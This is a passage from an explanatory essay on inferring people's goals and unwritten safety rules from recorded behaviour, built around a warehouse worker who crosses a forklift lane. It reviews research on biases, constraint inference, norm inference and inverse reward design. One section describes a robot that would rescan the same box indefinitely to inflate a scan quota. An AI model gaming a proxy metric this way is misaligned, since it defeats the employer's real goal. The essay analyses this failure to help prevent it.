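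This seems to conflict with the warehouse example, where a model without a quota fits the trips perfectly but gets k wrong by eight seconds. The two are consistent because Hong and colleagues measure a model's error at the true reward function. If the true k is 13.2, the model without a quota predicts crossings on 7% of trips when the worker crosses on 80%, so by their measure it is a very bad model. The engineers can't discover this from the footage, because they don't know the true k and the model fits perfectly with the wrong one. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that this kind of ambiguity doesn't arise.

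In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for people who misperceive what happens to them. If one crossing in ten ends in a near miss and a worker notices only half of the near misses, that worker will behave exactly like an observant worker in a warehouse where one crossing in twenty ends in a near miss. An observer who sees only actions can't tell the two apart, however long they watch. A head camera might help, since it can record near misses that the worker overlooked.

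Biechy and colleagues also show that intervention can expose *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. If an observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person abandons it, while a biased person keeps choosing it. The same test can fail for someone who misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate, regardless of their beliefs. Researchers should not stage near misses with real forklifts, but they might be able to use a simulator.

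### Building in known biases

One reply is that psychologists know a good deal about how people go wrong, and engineers can build that knowledge into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which rewards lose value steeply over short delays. People who discount this way prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 they take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

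Evans and colleagues simulate a person looking for lunch. In one episode, the person sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Over three episodes, they eat doughnuts twice and reach the cafe once. A model that doesn't include the bias infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe and sometimes give in to temptation. Similarly, if a box carrier starts each shift meaning to use the walkway but usually crosses, a method of this kind might infer that they value safety.

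Evans and colleagues compared their model's conclusion with the judgement of 50 people, and 54% agreed with it that the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so this is not a clear majority. The comparison also measures agreement with human judges, who may be wrong.

The larger difficulty is knowing which bias to include in the robot's model of the person. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, someone who plans only a few steps ahead may settle for a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further off. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, when the robot's model included the correct type of bias, the bias sometimes made the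 person's goals easier to infer.

Newer work extends the list of biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) covers what people attend to, which matters if the worker never looks down the lane. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, which would suit a newcomer who is still learning how the shift works.

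### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn demonstrators' biases without a preset list of them. They simulated 12 demonstrators in small grid worlds, some rational and some biased, and added random noise to half of them. A neural network learned how each demonstrator turned goals into actions. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the demonstrator's goals for some tasks or that the demonstrator was close to rational.

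The table compares these methods with assuming a type of demonstrator. The middle column shows the share of the best possible reward that a robot earned by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over all 12 demonstrators. The last column shows how well each method predicted the fully rational demonstrator's actions in new grids.

| Assumption | Share of best possible reward | Accuracy of predicted actions |
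|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned, with goals known for some tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned, starting from a rational one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned from scratch, with no known goals | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicts actions best, but the goals it infers are almost useless. A company that chose a method by how well it predicts held-out footage would pick the one that is worst at inferring goals.

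Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. For the rational demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the method that was given some of the goals. When noise was added to the same demonstrator, the exact planner earned only 8.7%. The experiments used no human data. Better networks might narrow the gap on the rational demonstrator, but they would not remove the need for an assumption about goals or rationality.

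### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it, and no observation can establish them. For the warehouse, engineers might assume that workers want to avoid injury and that hurrying to meet a quota is not a goal in itself. The limits that Kim and colleagues ask for on how far each worker falls short are another way of stating such assumptions. (Who should settle them is a separate question.)

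People often make assumptions like these, and may start very young. In 1995, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to pull a toy apart. Many of the children then pulled it apart, though they had never seen anyone succeed. In 2002, György Gergely and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants copied her method. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, apparently because they took the blanket to be the reason she hadn't used her hands. Other researchers have proposed simpler explanations for that result.

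A quota, rather like the blanket, explains why someone does a job in an odd way. But a robot trained on head-camera footage can't see the quota, whereas the infants could see the blanket.

### Observations that would help

If engineers assume that the worker's reliability and dislike of the lane stay the same from week to week, lifting the quota is a powerful way to tell pressure from preference. Under the pressure explanation, w returns to 1 and k is 13.2, so the worker should cross on about 7% of trips. Under the preference explanation, the worker never felt any pressure and k is 5.2, so they should keep crossing on 80%. Ten trips would usually be enough to distinguish the two. Exactly one crossing in ten would be almost 90,000 times as likely under the pressure explanation as under the preference explanation.

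The same test cannot separate a preference from a false belief or a habit. To test for a false belief, the employer could install a light that shows when a forklift is in the lane. To test for a habit, it could close the lane for a few weeks and then reopen it. The table shows the crossing rates that each explanation predicts, assuming that forklifts are in the lane on half of all trips and that closing the lane breaks the habit completely.

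| Explanation | Quota lifted | Warning light added | Lane closed, then reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mild dislike of the lane | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pressure from the quota | 7% | 80% | 80% |
| False belief that the lane is nearly empty | 80% | 49% | 80% |
| Habit on three-quarters of trips | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Real workers will not fit neatly into one row. Someone who started crossing because of the quota might keep crossing out of convenience after the quota is lifted, as Reason observed of other violations. The test would then wrongly point to a preference. Workers may also doubt that the employer has lifted the quota, especially if a supervisor is still counting boxes. The trial should probably last weeks rather than ten trips.

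None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because the planner that ignores all goals fits whatever the worker does after the quota is lifted, just as it fitted what they did before. The test is informative only because engineers have dismissed that planner.

Amazon came close to such a trial when it paused discipline for slow work during the pandemic, but its disputed internal study examined injuries rather than shortcuts.

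If an employer won't lift the quota, engineers can only calculate what would happen without it, as economists regularly do with other policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been high and had varied little. The researchers estimated what drivers wanted under the existing tax, then calculated how they would respond to a lower one. The 7% for the warehouse comes from the same kind of calculation, and its accuracy depends on the guess that the quota doubles the cost of time.

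Evans and colleagues' work suggests an easier observation to make. Some of their simulated people foresee temptation and take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. Similarly, an employer could let workers decide at the start of a shift whether to lock a gate across the lane. Those who lock it probably regard their own crossings as lapses, though some might lock it to please the supervisor.

### Asking the workers

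Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice, holding a strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he can't lose. Her call fits both of these opposite goals, but anyone who could inspect her reasoning would know which one she had.

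Asking workers is the closest a robot company can come to such an inspection. A worker can explain that the walkway was blocked, that they thought forklifts didn't run before nine, or that the shift was 40 boxes behind. Amazon employees told the Senate committee that they skipped step stools to keep up their rates, a reason no camera would have recorded.

A robot can also ask for a demonstration instead of an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first give some demonstrations, then give more that focus on something the robot is unsure about. The method assumes that both sets reflect the same goals but different patterns of attention. In the warehouse, the robot might ask the worker to carry a few boxes while thinking about the lane. If the worker used the walkway every time, that would suggest either that the earlier crossings came from inattention or that the worker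 was now doing what they guessed the company wanted to see.

Workers' answers can mislead for the same reason. A worker who admits to liking the shortcut may be disciplined, while blaming the quota is safer and may win sympathy. Suppose 90% of the workers who cross because of the quota would say so, and 60% of the others would also blame it. Hearing a worker blame the quota then multiplies the odds that pressure explains the crossing by only 1.5. Seeing the worker take the walkway once after the quota is lifted multiplies those odds by 4.7.

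Even an honest worker may not know why they acted as they did. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. A worker who crosses out of habit could likewise come up with a sensible explanation when asked, and time pressure is an obvious one.

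Companies can reduce some of these problems by having someone other than the employer ask, by promising that answers won't lead to discipline, and by asking why people on the shift cross, rather than why this particular worker does. The answers are probably most useful for suggesting explanations the engineers had not considered. Someone who has only watched the footage is unlikely to think of checking for pallets on the walkway, but once a worker mentions them, the engineers can check in a minute.

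## Inferring safety rules from people who break them

So far, a number of seconds, k, has represented the worker's attitude to the forklift lane, and a large enough time saving can outweigh it. A safety rule, by contrast, forbids crossing the lane no matter how much time that would save. Engineers use *constraint inference* to try to learn such prohibitions from behaviour. They supply the reward for the task, such as minus one point per second, and look for behaviour that would score well but that the demonstrators avoid. If a worker keeps spending 20 seconds on a trip that could take 12, something may forbid the quicker route.

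*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion takes the short bridge, and the lion eats it. A robot that has watched experts take the longer route can infer that it should avoid the short bridge, even if it never learns why. The experts in this example all know about the lion, and none of them is under pressure to take the short bridge to meet a quota.

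### Finding the most likely rule

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, turns the idea into a calculation:

1. Describe the task and its reward without the unknown rule.
2. Use the maximum-entropy formula to work out how probable each route would be. With β at 0.5, someone who cares only about time takes the lane on 98.2% of trips and the walkway on 1.8%.
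3. For each candidate rule, delete every route that breaks it and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.
4. Choose the rule that makes the recorded trips most probable. This is the one that deletes the most probability without deleting any recorded trip.
5. Add that rule to the list and repeat until another rule would barely improve the fit.

Each candidate rule bans a single place, action or feature. If engineers allowed any combination of bans, the best-fitting rule would always ban everything the demonstrators hadn't done.

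The method works well for a worker who always takes the walkway. The probability of a walkway trip is 1.8% without a ban on the lane and 100% with one, so one such trip is about 56 times as probable with the ban, and three are more than 170,000 times as probable.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three clear squares as forbidden.

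### What a single crossing does

A *hard constraint* is a rule that allows no exceptions. If a hard constraint bans crossing the lane, a crossing has a probability of zero, and so does any set of recordings that contains one. Suppose a worker takes the walkway 999 times and crosses the lane once. Without a ban, the probability of this record has more than 1,700 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. That is still more than zero, so the method rejects the ban.

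It can also forbid something harmless. Suppose the warehouse has a storage aisle that would get a box to the dock in 16 seconds. The aisle is safe and open to everyone, but nobody uses it because the door sticks. The method then gets both quick routes wrong:

| Route | Time | Trips in 100 if only time matters | Recorded trips | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift lane | 12 seconds | 86.7 | 80 | Allowed |
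| Storage aisle | 16 seconds | 11.7 | 0 | Forbidden |
| Walkway | 20 seconds | 1.6 | 20 | Allowed |

Banning the aisle makes the 100 recorded trips about 260,000 times as probable. This improvement also exceeds the stopping threshold Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments.

The method can miss a rule against something people would rarely do anyway. In a test on a simulated grid, it missed a ban on one diagonal move because the move led away from the goal. The warehouse footage likewise wouldn't reveal a rule against carrying boxes up the fire stairs.

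Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without violations, and suggest that later work relax this requirement. Recordings with violations still contain some information, since the box carrier uses the walkway about 11 times as often as someone who cared only about time would.

### Rules with a budget

Anwar and colleagues replace the list of candidate rules with a neural network that scores each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). A simulated robot learns to maximise the task reward while avoiding actions that currently score low. Training then lowers the network's scores for what the robot does and raises them for what the experts did, and the two steps repeat. An extra training term favours explanations with few prohibitions. The learned constraints can transfer to a robot with a different body.

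In this framework, a forbidden action has a cost, and a policy must keep its average total cost within a budget. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, while a larger one gives a *soft constraint*, which tolerates some violations. Anwar and colleagues aim for hard constraints and assume that the expert obeys them, but in practice they use a very small budget instead of zero because the network never outputs exactly 1.

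A soft constraint can fit the box carrier's behavior only by making the rule almost meaningless. Suppose the budget is an average of 0.01 per trip. The worker crosses on 80% of trips, so to match the recordings, each crossing can count for at most 0.0125 on a scale where 1 means forbidden. A robot that saves as much time as it can within the same budget will also cross on 80% of trips. Engineers could count each crossing as 1 and let the robot cross once in 100 trips, but then they would be setting the rule themselves.

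Another option is to infer a rule that limits risk. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraints. The 80 crossings contradict the rule "stay out of the lane", but they don't contradict "avoid collisions" if the worker accepts a small chance of one. A robot with the same tolerance would still cross, and it might take that risk many more times a day than one person does.

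### Two methods from 2026

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, an algorithm that penalizes the robot for entering unfamiliar states rather than trying to list the rules. A network estimates how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations, and the penalty is larger for less likely states. The algorithm also keeps its estimate of the reward available from unfamiliar states low, so that the robot isn't drawn to them.

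Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. Every demonstration had a safety cost of zero. The table compares SafeQIL with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that had no information about safety.

| Task | Safety cost, ordinary algorithm | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
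| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Drive to buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92%, but never to the human level. Its rewards on the last two tasks were negative, which suggests that it mostly failed at them. On the circling task, a rival method had a lower cost, 5.5, with about the same reward.

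In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) present CF-KKT, a method for teaching a robot what to avoid without staging accidents. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the world responds to actions. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, alters the actions slightly and predicts what would have happened. If an altered version would have earned more reward than the expert did, the method treats it as a violation, because an expert who behaves optimally within the rules would have taken any better option that the rules allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference holds for perfect experts and exact predictions, and use it as an approximation elsewhere.

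In four simulated mazes, they measured how well the learned forbidden zones matched the real ones by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method, ICSDICE, which also had access to recordings that could include violations. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. One four-legged robot spent about 15 steps out of 1,000 in violation with CF-KKT, compared with 82 with ICSDICE.

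Both methods assume that the demonstrators obey the rules, and CF-KKT also assumes that they are close to optimal. SafeQIL would treat the forklift lane as familiar and therefore safe, while penalising the harmless storage aisle. CF-KKT would get contradictory evidence. The 20 walkway trips suggest that the lane is forbidden, because cutting across it would have saved time, but the other 80 trips use the lane, which implies that it is allowed if the demonstrators are assumed to obey the rules.

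A company could delete the crossings first, but its reviewers would need to know the rule that the method is supposed to infer. The method could still infer other unwritten rules that everyone follows. Footage from the weeks after safety training might also contain fewer violations, even of rules the reviewers don't know.

### Rules that survive violations

Norm inference tries to find a rule even when people sometimes break it. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, write candidate norms in a logic that can express "always", "eventually" and "until". They measure a violation by the smallest number of moments one would have to delete from a recording for the rest to comply, with later moments counting for less. A norm scores well if it is short and the demonstrators violate it much less than a robot acting at random would.

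The logic can express rules that depend on the past. In one simulated example, a care robot may help a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. Standard IRL uses only the present state, and in each of 500 trials its choices were wrong between 30% and 70% of the time. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that adding the last signal to the state would fix this, but the engineers would have to know that the signal mattered. Warehouses have similar rules, such as waiting for a forklift driver's wave before crossing.

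Because the method compares workers with random behaviour, it can infer a norm that they break on a minority of trips. A robot that chose between the two routes by coin toss would cross on 50% of trips. Workers who cross on 20% do so much less often than that, so the method can find the lane rule. The box carrier crosses on 80%, so the norm that best distinguishes this worker from a coin toss is "always take the lane".

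Rules can also conflict, and a person may break one to keep another. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, by Kasenberg and Scheutz, starts from a known set of norms and infers how much weight people give to each. For the box carrier, it would probably infer that delivering on time outweighs staying out of the lane. A robot that used those weights would cross the lane too, but because each rule is separate from its weight, a deployer could keep the lane rule and raise its weight.

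In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) model a newcomer who assumes that everyone else mostly follows a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. Each action that seems to go against someone's interest raises the probability of a norm that would explain it, and each violation lowers the probability of the norm it breaks. In the warehouse, if β is 0.5 and anyone who accepts the rule considers a crossing as bad as a minute's delay, one crossing cancels out the evidence from between six and seven walkway trips. The newcomer therefore keeps inferring the rule as long as people cross on fewer than about 13% of trips. This allows far more violations than a hard constraint would, but workers on this shift cross too often for the newcomer to infer the rule.

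Oldenburg and Tan tested the approach in a simulated orchard with 68 possible norms, five of them real. After 300 steps, the newcomer had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned the river before it got that bad. It also tended to miss a real duty to pay the river's cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed.

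### What changes when the supervisor arrives

People who break a rule often show that they know about it. They may look over their shoulder, wait for someone to leave or warn a colleague that the boss is coming. Footage could therefore reveal a rule that almost nobody follows. Oldenburg and Tan note that a sanction also shows that a norm exists, and gives people a reason to comply, but they leave sanctions out of their experiments.

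Suppose the box carrier crosses on 80% of trips when alone and 20% when a supervisor is present. The first rate gives a k of about 5.2 seconds, as before. For the second, 0.5(8 − k) = ln(0.2/0.8), so k is about 10.8 seconds. The supervisor's presence therefore raises k by about 5.5 seconds.

This is good evidence that the worker knows about a rule. Two crossings in ten supervised trips are 4,096 times as likely if the supervisor lowers the rate to 20% as they are if the supervisor makes no difference. A newcomer who had never heard of the rule would have no reason to change routes. (The engineers should still check that supervisors don't tend to visit when forklift traffic is heaviest.)

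The 5.5 seconds measure the worker's fear of a sanction, not the value of the rule. If supervisors act on one in ten of the crossings they see, a telling-off is as bad for the worker as 55 seconds of walking. Doubling the punishment might double the 5.5 seconds without making the forklifts more dangerous. A pointless rule could produce the same number if supervisors enforced it as strictly. If supervisors cared more about the quota than the lane, their arrival might increase crossings.

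A robot that learned both values of k would, as with behaviour cloning, use the walkway under supervision, when the lane counts as 22.8 seconds against the walkway's 20, and cross the lane when alone. Removing the supervisor's effect, on the grounds that nobody can discipline a robot, would make it cross every time. Applying the effect permanently would keep the robot out of this lane, but it would still enter another lane where crossing saved 15 seconds.

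Concealment also helps distinguish kinds of rule-breaking. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues divide deliberate violations into direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling. Someone who crosses the lane to escape a fire has no reason to hide it from the supervisor, and a protester probably wants the supervisor to see. Someone who waits until the supervisor has gone is more likely to be just saving time. But on a shift where the violation is routine and supervisors ignore it, workers may have no reason to hide it, and there may be no sanction to record.

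We can learn more about a danger from how carefully people act around it. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, point out that ordinary IRL has trouble telling a catastrophe from something merely unpleasant, since people avoid both. They built a small game in which players walk beside a cliff and can give up some reward for more reliable steps. A standard method that didn't use information about players' care greatly underestimated how bad the fall was, even after 10,000 simulated runs. When that information was included, ten games played by one of the researchers were enough to show that the fall was very bad, although the estimates varied a lot.

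The box carrier might show similar care while breaking the rule. Suppose the worker stops for two seconds to look both ways before each crossing, and believes that this cuts the chance of a collision from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The pause is worthwhile only if a collision is at least as bad as a delay of about 2,200 seconds. A robot could learn from this that collisions are very bad, which it could not learn from the choice of route alone. It would still need to know how often forklifts come through, and copying the pause would be useless if the robot didn't check for them.

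### Writing the rules down

The employer could tell the robot directly not to enter the forklift lane. In 2009, roboticists dismissed building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into real machines because the laws are in English, asking "how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, into the instructions of a model that controls a robot.

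The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise undesirable actions, drawing on hospital injury reports and on images from robots and people wearing head cameras. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway, is in a hurry and could leave without putting up warning signs. A model that had only copied hurried custodians might well leave without putting them up. With the best constitution, the model's answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, which was better than with no constitution or with rules that people had written. Automatically amending the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

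A model that understands a rule in text may still fail to apply it to a scene. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models explicit limits and asked them to point to suitable objects in images. In one case, the robot could lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, though extra training on such constraints helped. The leading models could name the likely injury in a written scenario more than 90% of the time, but two of them did 27 and 40 percentage points worse on video. These models date from September 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

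In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks a person for help. Asking for help would be useful when pallets block the walkway, because a robot that has learned only to stay out of the lane can only stop.

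None of these benchmarks contains the rules of a particular warehouse. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised workplaces. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution because rules must fit local laws, cultures and organisations.

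Someone therefore has to write the site's rules, and written rules have the faults that Reason and Hollnagel found in procedures for people. They can be out of date, too numerous to follow all at once or wrong in an emergency. To obey a ban on entering the lane, the robot must also be able to recognise the lane when the paint has worn off. Even with a rule in its instructions, the robot may follow a habit it learned from thousands of recorded crossings, and testing its answers to questions would not detect this.

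The footage can make the written rules more useful. Scobee and Sastry suggest restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, and a site's rulebook could serve as one. That would keep the method from inferring a ban on the storage aisle, and the recordings would show how often, and in what conditions, workers break each rule. A violation rate of 80% is a good reason to check for pallets, review the quota and ask whether the rule makes sense. But engineers should not let the robot infer from the footage whether the rule holds. In the calculation based on Oldenburg and Tan's approach, the worker's 100 trips would lead the robot to reject the rule even if it started with odds of a billion to one in the rule's favour.

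## Choosing between the worker's, the employer's and the rule-maker's intentions

Suppose the robot company asks people what they want instead of guessing, and everyone answers honestly. The worker considers a crossing about as bad as 5.2 extra seconds of walking. The shift manager doesn't mind crossings at all, and the safety manager considers one as bad as a minute's delay. The robot will cross the lane if it adopts the worker's or the shift manager's view, but use the walkway if it adopts the safety manager's. More footage won't make these answers agree, because each describes what a different person wants, so somebody has to decide whose answer the robot should follow.

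### What the worker knows

The best reason to follow the worker's intentions is that people who do a job usually know it better than anyone else. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) draws on two years of trials of voice assistants and chatbots in factories and analyses comments from 40 operators and managers. One operator had restarted a stalled filling line by pouring water over a canister, a trick that was not in any manual. Others ran certain products slowly because they foamed. The standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. A robot that followed those instructions would probably do the job worse than one that copied the operators.

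A robot that imitated the operators would pick up other habits too. The operators had cards for small maintenance tasks, and they often turned the cards over without doing the tasks.

Workers also have a claim that doesn't depend on how useful their knowledge is. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which applies labour process theory to computing, describes workers who were hard to replace because managers couldn't access their bodily knowledge. They lost bargaining power once they could no longer keep that knowledge to themselves. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, told NPR that recording workers without an explanation is "exploitation of labor".

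Office workers seem to share some of this unease. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as handling a complaint about a manager. A language model then summarised the know-how in their work, and they decided whether others could reuse it. They were less willing to share it with AI systems than with human colleagues. Those asked about reuse by AI expected to lose more control over their expertise, and participants said they would be more willing to share if they kept control and received credit. The study did not involve robots or manual work, but a packer whose movements train a replacement has at least as much reason to worry.

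None of this gives the worker much authority over the forklift lane, because knowing how to carry an awkward box doesn't entitle anyone to make a forklift driver brake. The worker's 5.2 seconds also reflects a concern for their own body that makes little sense for a robot. If engineers remove the fear of injury because a robot can't be hurt, k falls and crossing the lane looks even better, although the driver is in no less danger. A worker who crosses only to meet the quota also hasn't asked for the robot to cross, and might be happy for it to take 20 seconds.

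### What the employer wants

The employer pays for the work, decides where the goods should go and usually has legal duties if the robot hurts someone. Managers can also compare workers in a way that one worker can't. In the factories that Kernan Freire and colleagues studied, managers saw large differences in speed between experienced operators and wanted everyone to follow a single best practice. Some operators preferred their own techniques for tuning the machines, though they were more open to learning from others when a fault had stopped production. The managers still relied on workers' judgement, insisting that an expert operator approve whatever the system passed on.

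In the warehouse, the employer's quota may be incompatible with its safety rule. Counting only the walk to the dock, a worker can make 180 trips an hour by the walkway or 300 by crossing the lane. The worker can therefore meet a quota of 170 without breaking the rule, but a quota of 250 leaves an average of 14.4 seconds a trip and requires crossing on at least 70% of trips. An employer who sets that quota may have decided to tolerate crossings, or someone in the office may have copied last month's average without asking how workers reached it.

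### When the quota counts scans

An employer sets a quota as a means to some other goal. Suppose the quota counts barcode scans at the dock. At first, workers scan each box once, so the number of scans equals the number of deliveries. Workers then discover that they can raise their count by taking the light boxes first and leaving the heavy ones for the next shift, or by scanning the same box twice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the similar example of a repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs, which tempts them to mislead customers about what their cars need.

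If a second scan takes two seconds and the worker makes one on 60% of trips, IRL can estimate v, the value of a scan in seconds. With β at 0.5, the equation is 0.5(v − 2) = ln(0.6/0.4), so v is about 2.8. Every further scan also takes two seconds and is worth 2.8, so this reward function gives the robot no reason to stop after two scans. Unless the engineers also reward deliveries generously, the robot will keep scanning one box until its battery runs out. The worker stops after two, perhaps because a third scan would look suspicious. The robot may also undervalue heavy boxes, since the worker leaves them whenever a light one is available.

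Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offer a way to avoid taking such a measure literally. They treat the reward function that someone writes down, the *proxy*, as evidence about the true one. A proxy is likely if it would have led to good results in the situation its designer had in mind. In symbols,

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

where w lists the true value of each feature, such as a scan, a delivery or a second, and φ lists how much of each feature the proxy would produce in the designer's situation. Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

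P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have chosen.

Suppose the employer could have set a quota for either scans or deliveries. Before anyone scanned twice, workers would have made one scan and one delivery per trip under either quota. An employer who cared about scans was therefore as likely to choose the scan quota as one who cared about deliveries, so the robot can't tell from that choice which the employer wanted. If it was 95% sure the employer wanted deliveries before seeing the scan quota, it should still be 95% sure afterward.

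To act under this uncertainty, the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method picks the plan whose worst-case reward is highest across the plausible reward functions. The table uses assumed values of 20 points for whichever feature matters and minus one point for each extra second.

| Plan at the dock | If scans matter | If deliveries matter | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
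| Scan twice | 38 | 18 | 18 |
| Scan five times | 92 | 12 | 12 |

The cautious robot scans once. A robot that planned for the average reward would scan repeatedly if it saw more than a 10% chance that scans were what mattered.

The experiments used a simulated robot crossing a grid. Its designer expected a map of dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but on lava one read "target" and the other "grass". The scan quota similarly involves two measures that match at first and later diverge. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods performed worse when software first sorted the terrain into the known types. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't test the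 formula's assumption about how people choose proxies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the warehouse, such a robot might avoid a safe new aisle.

The method also requires engineers to know what the employer had in mind when setting the quota for boxes. If the employer assumed everyone would use the walkway, the quota is consistent with a penalty of 0, 8 or 60 seconds for a crossing, so a cautious robot keeps out of the lane. If the employer set the quota at 250 after watching people cross for a month, the quota is evidence that the employer accepts crossings.

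Comparing quotas from several sites could help reveal what the employer intends. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that infers a single true reward function from several proxies, each written for a different environment. An employer who asks for 280 boxes an hour at a site without forklifts, but only 170 at a site with a forklift lane to avoid, has probably allowed time for workers to use the walkway. The method assumes that the designer considers each environment separately, so it would mislead if head office sent the same quota to every site.

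*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states a more basic assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward function. That is plausible for one engineer, but a company whose shift manager and safety manager disagree may not have a single true reward function for the robot to find.

### How workers fill the gaps

Employers could write better instructions, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that those instructions will never be complete. Lawyers and economists have long recognised the same problem in contracts. People can't foresee every situation, writing everything down costs too much, and a court can't check some of the facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

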